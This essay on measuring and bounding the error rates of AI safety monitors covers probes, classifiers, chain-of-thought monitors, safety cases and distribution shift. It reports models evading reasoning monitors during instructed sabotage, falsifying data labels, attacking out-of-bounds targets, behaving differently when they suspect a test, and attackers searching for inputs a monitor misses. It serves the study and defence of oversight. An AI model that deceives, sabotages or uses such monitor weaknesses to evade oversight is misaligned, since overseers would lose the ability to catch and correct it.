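An operator could adapt the method to a monitor whose verdicts vary from run to run by running it many times on each harmful test case, recording how often the case gets through, and extrapolating to the cases the monitor is most likely to miss. She could use this forecast to identify risks in a monitor that has passed the 299-case test, but it would not replace the bound, because it has no stated confidence level and depends on the tail continuing in the same pattern. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and always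 to requests from the same distribution. They point out that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

### From a test result to a safety case

One way to decide whether the evidence is good enough to run the agent is to build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A test of the monitor supports one claim in that argument. To combine this claim with the others, the operator needs the probability that it is true, and the 95% confidence from the zero-miss rule is not that probability.

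She can get a probability if she starts with a prior. If she considers every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test, then 299 catches without a miss make different claims probable to different degrees:

| Claim about the miss rate | Probability after 299 catches |
|---|---:|
| Below 2% | 99.8% |
| Below 1% | 95.1% |
| Below 0.1% | 25.9% |

The same evidence justifies more confidence in a weak claim than in a strong one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, stress that the probability stated in a claim is different from the confidence that the claim is true. They compare that confidence to the record of a weather forecaster, who may be right 95% of the time when she predicts sun.

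Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of a published argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The part concerns whether the system's developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The method offers two ways to combine probabilities. One multiplies them, which assumes the claims are independent. The other adds up the doubt in each claim and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound however the claims are related. Seven components need a probability, and with either calculation each must be about 99.3% for the part to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to justify, and a whole safety case has many more components.

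Suppose the monitor's operator is 95% sure of the test result if its assumptions hold, 90% sure that the cases were representative, 95% sure of the labels and 99% sure that nobody has changed the monitor since. Multiplying these figures gives an overall confidence of 80%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 79%. If she extends the test to 916 cases without a miss, her confidence in the test result rises to 99.99%, but the product rises only to 85%. Beyond that point, more cases of the same kind would add almost nothing, and she should work on how she draws and labels them instead.

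The 90% figure for representativeness does not come from a measurement. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a more thorough argument can score worse, because each additional claim adds some doubt. They caution too that claims are often dependent. For instance, the same team and budget may be responsible for several of them. Barrett and colleagues still find the exercise useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first.

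Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on tests of a finished system. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one step of the argument. They want developers to identify hazards early, remove or reduce them, record who accepts the remaining risk, and keep revising the safety case until the system is retired. An operator who followed this advice would include the sandbox, the backups and a rule for retesting after each update in the safety case, along with the 299 test cases.

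That would make the argument less dependent on a single number, but it wouldn't tell her how much each measure helps. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers have collected little hard evidence on how much good practice improves reliability. The operator can explain why a backup outside the agent's reach limits the damage from a miss, but she can't say how likely the backup is to work when she needs it without knowing how often such backups have failed.

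## What measurements of AI safety monitors show, and when they stop applying

A bound from 299 test cases applies only to harmful actions from the same source as those cases. Figures that developers have published since 2025 partly show how much this restriction matters in practice. In one Google DeepMind study, the same monitor missed 2% of one collection of attacks and 42% of another.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

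The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Anthropic ran it alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Even without labels, this shows that the false alarm rate would be only about 0.05% if every flag were a mistake. Anthropic's original system had refused 0.38% of requests, but most of that drop can't be due to the new design, because a rebuilt version of the old design flagged only 0.073%. Two intermediate designs also flagged less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%).

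Misses are harder to count. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single attack that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of points, and an answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. In about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, the testers found one attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions.

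One such attack in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because most attempts are unfinished ideas that might not have elicited anything harmful from an unguarded model either. A single attack is also a weak basis for comparing the newer system with the old design, against which testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts. If both systems were equally weak, and attacks turned up independently at a constant rate, the newer system would still have shown one or none about 15% of the time.

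Anthropic also tested its probes on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work it had never used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time. The researchers then combined probes with classifiers, and chose the weights by their results on these same exchanges, which makes the combined figures slightly too favourable. (Equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination, so the effect is probably small.)

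The result also depended on who did the testing. Against one of the intermediate designs, the paid testers found no attack that got all eight answers at close to full detail. Experts outside the programme found such attacks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Probes on internal activations

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes need very little extra computation because they use activations, numbers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions that resemble them. The researchers generated long prompts and conversations automatically, and an automated rater checked that the rewritten attacks still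 produced harmful answers.

The table compares a simple probe, the probe that the researchers selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as a monitor.

| Test data | Cases | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misses: short attacks | 431 | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks inside very long prompts | 231 | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: conversations that turn harmful gradually | 259 | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
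| Misses: attacks rewritten to escape notice | 431 | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 33,132 | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 149 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: ordinary very long prompts | 812 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Some of these case counts are inferred. For example, Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long attacks but excluded those that overlapped with the training data. The count of 231 is inferred from the published miss rates, which correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231. With seven misses in 231 cases, the selected probe's true miss rate on long attacks could be as high as about 6%.

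The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens (words or parts of words). If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is about −1. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. Relying on the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high score. One probe built on single highest scores missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

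An operator who had tested the simple probe only on short attacks would have expected it to miss about one in seven, and would not have known that it misses nearly all attacks in long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked well but raised the training cost 22-fold.

Every figure in the table also depends on the chosen threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Even so, if one short request in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and raise about 7,000 false alarms. They therefore recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of them to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

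### Deception detectors

Telling whether a model is deceiving someone is much harder than telling whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack, which an expert can usually do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to measure a detector of strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. Whether an example qualifies depends on what the model believes and wants.

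In one example, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The summaries look the same whether it planned to fool the monitor or acquired a habit of harsher wording without any representation of why that wording was rewarded.

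Many test sets avoid this problem by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, but the model may then be role-playing. In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie is sincere. These ambiguities can make a measured miss rate misleading. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases labelled deceptive, of which 950 are role-play, and a probe detects only role-play. It misses the other 50 cases, which gives a measured miss rate of 5%, even though it would miss every case of strategic deception.

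Researchers can learn more by changing what a model has been told about its reader and seeing whether its behavior changes. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs because of what her opponent believes will stop if she learns that he can see her cards. Smith and colleagues also consider labels based on the model's written reasoning, which they think are sound for current models but perhaps not for later ones.

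### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor of internal coding sessions flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the monitor catches cases that employees don't notice.

Researchers can be surer of the labels if they insert the bad behaviour themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a test in which researchers inserted commands that cheat on the task into 169 records of real agent work and asked language models to find them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 69% of them on average, and 55% of the commands it flagged were actual cheats. Claude Opus 5 had the best combined score, 65 out of 100. The 31% miss rate for commands may overstate the danger, because detecting one command can be enough to stop a run. But every record in the test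 contains a cheat, so a much larger share of flagged commands would be false alarms in ordinary logs.

Some tests fix the false alarm rate first. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) gives agents a hidden side task along with their main one, and sets the monitor's threshold so that it raises false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. This makes agents easier to compare, but a 5% rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example. If an operator raised the threshold to avoid them, the monitor would miss more harmful runs.

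Many studies of chain-of-thought monitors combine both error rates in one score. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, the score is

$$(1 - \text{miss rate}) \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

A coin toss scores 0.25 and the monitor in the running example scores 0.98. But the operator needs to know the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, because monitors that make very different errors can get the same score. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions and flags 50% of harmless ones scores 0.495, and so does one that misses 50% and flags 1%. The first would raise half a million false alarms a day, and the second would let fifty harmful actions through.

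Another approach is to measure the reasoning itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks received high ratings. Emmons and colleagues say that such ratings complement tests with deliberately evasive models but cannot replace them.

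### New tasks and chosen inputs

A monitor's error rates can change when the agent gets different work, even if nobody tries to deceive the monitor. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes, because a failed attempt can look like cheating. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of honest failures (the most that the study's main criterion allows) and 1% of honest successes. If the agent fails at 5% of its tasks, the false alarm rate is about 2%. If the operator gives the agent harder tasks and it fails at half of them, the same monitor's false alarm rate rises to 10.5%.

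A measured miss rate is even less reliable for inputs that someone chooses after studying the monitor. A miss rate of 1% describes harmful actions drawn at random. Someone who can try 300 different actions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If she then repeats that action, the monitor misses it every time. Sampling more harmful actions at random makes the 1% estimate more precise but doesn't measure how often she succeeds by repeating the one that worked.

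Adversarial tests only partly address this, because they measure what particular people achieved with particular tools in a limited time. Anthropic's outside experts had already shown how much the results can depend on who does the testing. Kramár and colleagues state that their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

### A model that changes under its monitor

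A chain-of-thought monitor relies on another model's written reasoning, which further training can change. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with a reward that favoured something other than the stated goal. The models learned to pursue the reward, but the monitor often judged their reasoning consistent with the stated goal. Most of its serious errors were misses. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the combined score by only about 0.1, because a stronger monitor can't recover information that the text doesn't contain.

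OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, similarly reports that this flagship model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior, and the model has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

That caution applies less to the standard tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which involve no such instruction. Astra performs a task, a second model answers a question about what Astra did, and a grader supplies the answer treated as correct. For example, researchers put a hint in a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. Monitors that saw only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything both scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths.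 Monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and sometimes empty reasoning. The grader's answers also had faults. In one test, most of the misses that reviewers examined were disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

To measure how well models control their reasoning, OpenAI told them to write it in a set style, such as only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. These figures are a warning sign, but one can't convert them into a miss rate. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the kind of control and the monitoring test.

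When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to carry out secret sabotage in a simulated copy of its systems, Astra was much better than Sol at escaping monitors that read only the models' reasoning. A monitor that saw the full record, and that OpenAI had designed to miss very little, caught almost all the sabotage. OpenAI's production system was held to a stricter standard and did worse, sometimes failing to give the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team. A miss rate therefore applies only to the monitor, model and definition of an alarm used to measure it.

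OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on what the reasoning contained, and it doubts that changes to the model's architecture are responsible. But architecture may matter more in later models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words gives a monitor less to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", in which a network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. They worried more that other companies would take the technique further than that Astra's own reasoning would be hard to read.

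A model can also look safer because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the flags are correct and the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaves about half as often. But if the monitor catches a little under half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models misbehave equally often. That would be a large drop in detection, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, but the flag counts alone can't rule it out.

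### Tests that the model recognises

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore vanish when a model believes its situation is real.

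Apollo's tests of Astra in 2026 had the same problem. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model, and could see its reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's test environments, Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

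Suppose a model never falsifies labels when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, a measured falsification rate of 0.17% implies a rate of 0.34% when it suspects nothing. If it recognises 99% of them, the implied rate is 17%. A model can suspect a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions suspicion may not show which case applies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activations.

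The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In simulated hacking exercises by UK AISI, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets and often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. OpenAI reports that UK AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 study of 37 open models, recommends that safety claims specify which aspect of test awareness researchers measured.

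A model's ability to detect simulations affects tests of the monitor as well as tests of the model, because many of the monitor's harmful test cases come from simulations. If the model misbehaves openly when it detects that nothing is at stake, those cases are easier to catch than those in real use. If it behaves well whenever it detects a simulation, the testers collect few harmful cases, and only from simulations it failed to detect.

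OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by making its simulations more realistic. It replays tasks from real sessions while another model simulates the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions (which came from several models). A judge asked to pick the original from two records chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. On tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the models put into words therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but unstated awareness could be.

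### Adding a penalty for distance

The simplest mathematical answer to a distribution shift is to assume the worst about whatever is new. If a monitor misses at most 1% of the harmful actions in a test, and 90% of the harmful actions in use come from the same distribution, the overall miss rate is at most

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%.$$

The operator has to know the 90%, and to learn it she would have to find and identify harmful actions in use.

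Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in 2010 that relies partly on unlabelled data. For any rule in a class of candidates,

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + D + \lambda.$$

$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single candidate achieves.

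The bound limits the error after the shift, but $\lambda$ depends on the new labels. Suppose an agent uploads a report every night, and one night the report starts to include patients' names, which the monitor's input does not show. The monitor's inputs are unchanged, so $D$ is zero. Only $\lambda$ reflects the change, and the operator can't compute it from unlabelled records. The bound also limits only pooled error, so it constrains misses very weakly.

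### A test before the verdict

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) define a learner that receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It tests the two sets, and if they pass, it returns a rule with a certificate that the rule's error on the new distribution is low. If they fail, it declines. The learner must also accept with high probability when the input distribution has not shifted, so it cannot satisfy the definition by always declining.

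In the earlier example of a risk score with a single correct cut-off, suppose the highest harmless score in the labelled data is 0.700 and the lowest harmful score is 0.702. Every cut-off that fits the data lies between these values, so all of them give the same verdict on any action outside the gap. The operator then checks 100,000 new, unlabelled actions. If only 20 fall in the gap, any fitting cut-off is wrong on at most about 0.02% of new actions, apart from sampling error. If 30,000 fall in the gap, the bound is about 30%, which is too high to be a useful certificate.

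An error of 0.02% may still include every harmful action, but she can avoid misses here by raising an alarm on every action in the gap. Both conclusions require the same cut-off to be correct before and after the shift. If the agent finds a harmful action that scores 0.3, that action lies far from the gap and the test can't reveal it. Klivans and colleagues also cover cases where no candidate rule is perfect, but without new labels, no test can detect a change that affects only the labels.

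Their efficient procedures cover fairly simple classes of rules, with training inputs that follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve. A language model that reads an agent's reasoning is far from that setting.

### Detecting harmful shifts

An operator may also keep the monitor and watch for signs that it has got worse. Many shifts in its inputs are harmless. If an agent starts working in a new programming language, the monitor's inputs will look very different, but it may judge them just as well. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore tests only for an increase in error. The method needs the old error rate, true labels for some new cases (the labels may arrive late), and the largest increase in error that the operator would tolerate. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the new error exceeds the upper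 bound on the old error by more than that increase.

In the running example, the upper bound on the miss rate was 3.5% on day 30. If the operator tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the alarm sounds once new cases show that the miss rate is above 4.5%. The procedure guarantees that false alarms are rare, even if she checks the results continuously and whatever form the shift takes. If the alarm stays silent, the miss rate may still have risen above 4.5%, because there may be too few labelled harmful cases to detect the increase.

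*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model's estimates of the first model's errors, so the test can run on every case. But if a new disguise fools both models, the monitor's miss rate rises while the estimate doesn't change. An attacker who has studied the monitor will tend to produce such disguises if the two models are similar.

### Monitoring the assumptions

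Safety proofs depend on assumptions, some of which engineers can check while a system runs. Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues developed a method for doing this on machines controlled by neural networks. Engineers first prove that the machine is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example that its sensors are accurate enough and that the model of its motion is correct. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine these estimates according to the logic of the proof.

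The output is a degree of confidence that the proof applies to the present situation. Its accuracy depends on how well each assumption monitor is calibrated. In a well-calibrated monitor, assumptions rated at 90% hold about 90% of the time. The monitors are calibrated on past data, so a shift away from that data can make them less accurate too. The method also can't warn about an assumption that the engineers forgot to write down.

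The operator of an AI safety monitor with a finite-sample bound could check whether new actions resemble the test cases, whether anyone has changed the monitor, and whether the agent has acquired new tools. If the checks fail, she should stop relying on the bound. These checks help less with a limit guarantee, which doesn't specify when the monitor will become accurate, even if its assumptions hold. A limit guarantee also assumes something about all future cases, such as that they are i.i.d., which no check of the present can confirm.

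### A target that keeps moving

The convergence proofs for learning from i.i.d. examples assume that the distribution never changes. If it changes a finite number of times, the monitor can start again after each change and still converge after the last one. The settling time then depends on when the last change happens, and the operator can't know that a given change is the last. If the changes never stop, there may be no settling time.

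Consider again the monitor that memorises the labels of a million equally likely situations. It receives a million labelled examples a day, so it sees each situation about once a day. With fixed labels, its expected error falls below 0.1% after about a week and then approaches zero. Now suppose the label of each situation reverses at random times, on average $x$ times a day. The monitor always uses the label it saw last, which may be out of date, and in the long run its expected error is

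$$\frac{x}{1+2x}.$$

| Average time between reversals | Long-run error |
|---:|---:|
| 100 days | 1.0% |
| 10 days | 8.3% |
| 1 day | 33.3% |

With a reversal every hundred days, the error settles just below 1% and never reaches 0.1%. With a reversal every ten days, it never gets down to 1%, so the monitor has no settling time for an operator who requires 1%. Collecting labels for longer at the same rate doesn't help, because old labels lose their value as fast as new ones arrive. With ten times as many labels a day, the monitor would learn fast enough that a reversal every ten days would raise the error only as much as one every hundred days does now.

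In this example the labels reverse at random, regardless of what the monitor has learned, but attackers can respond to what it has learned. Suppose the operator retrains the monitor every night on all the harmful actions found so far, and by noon each day someone finds a new kind that it clears. The monitor then learns to catch every earlier attack but still misses the current one every afternoon, for as long as this continues. The theorem that the monitor converges assumes i.i.d. data, so it doesn't apply to this operator.
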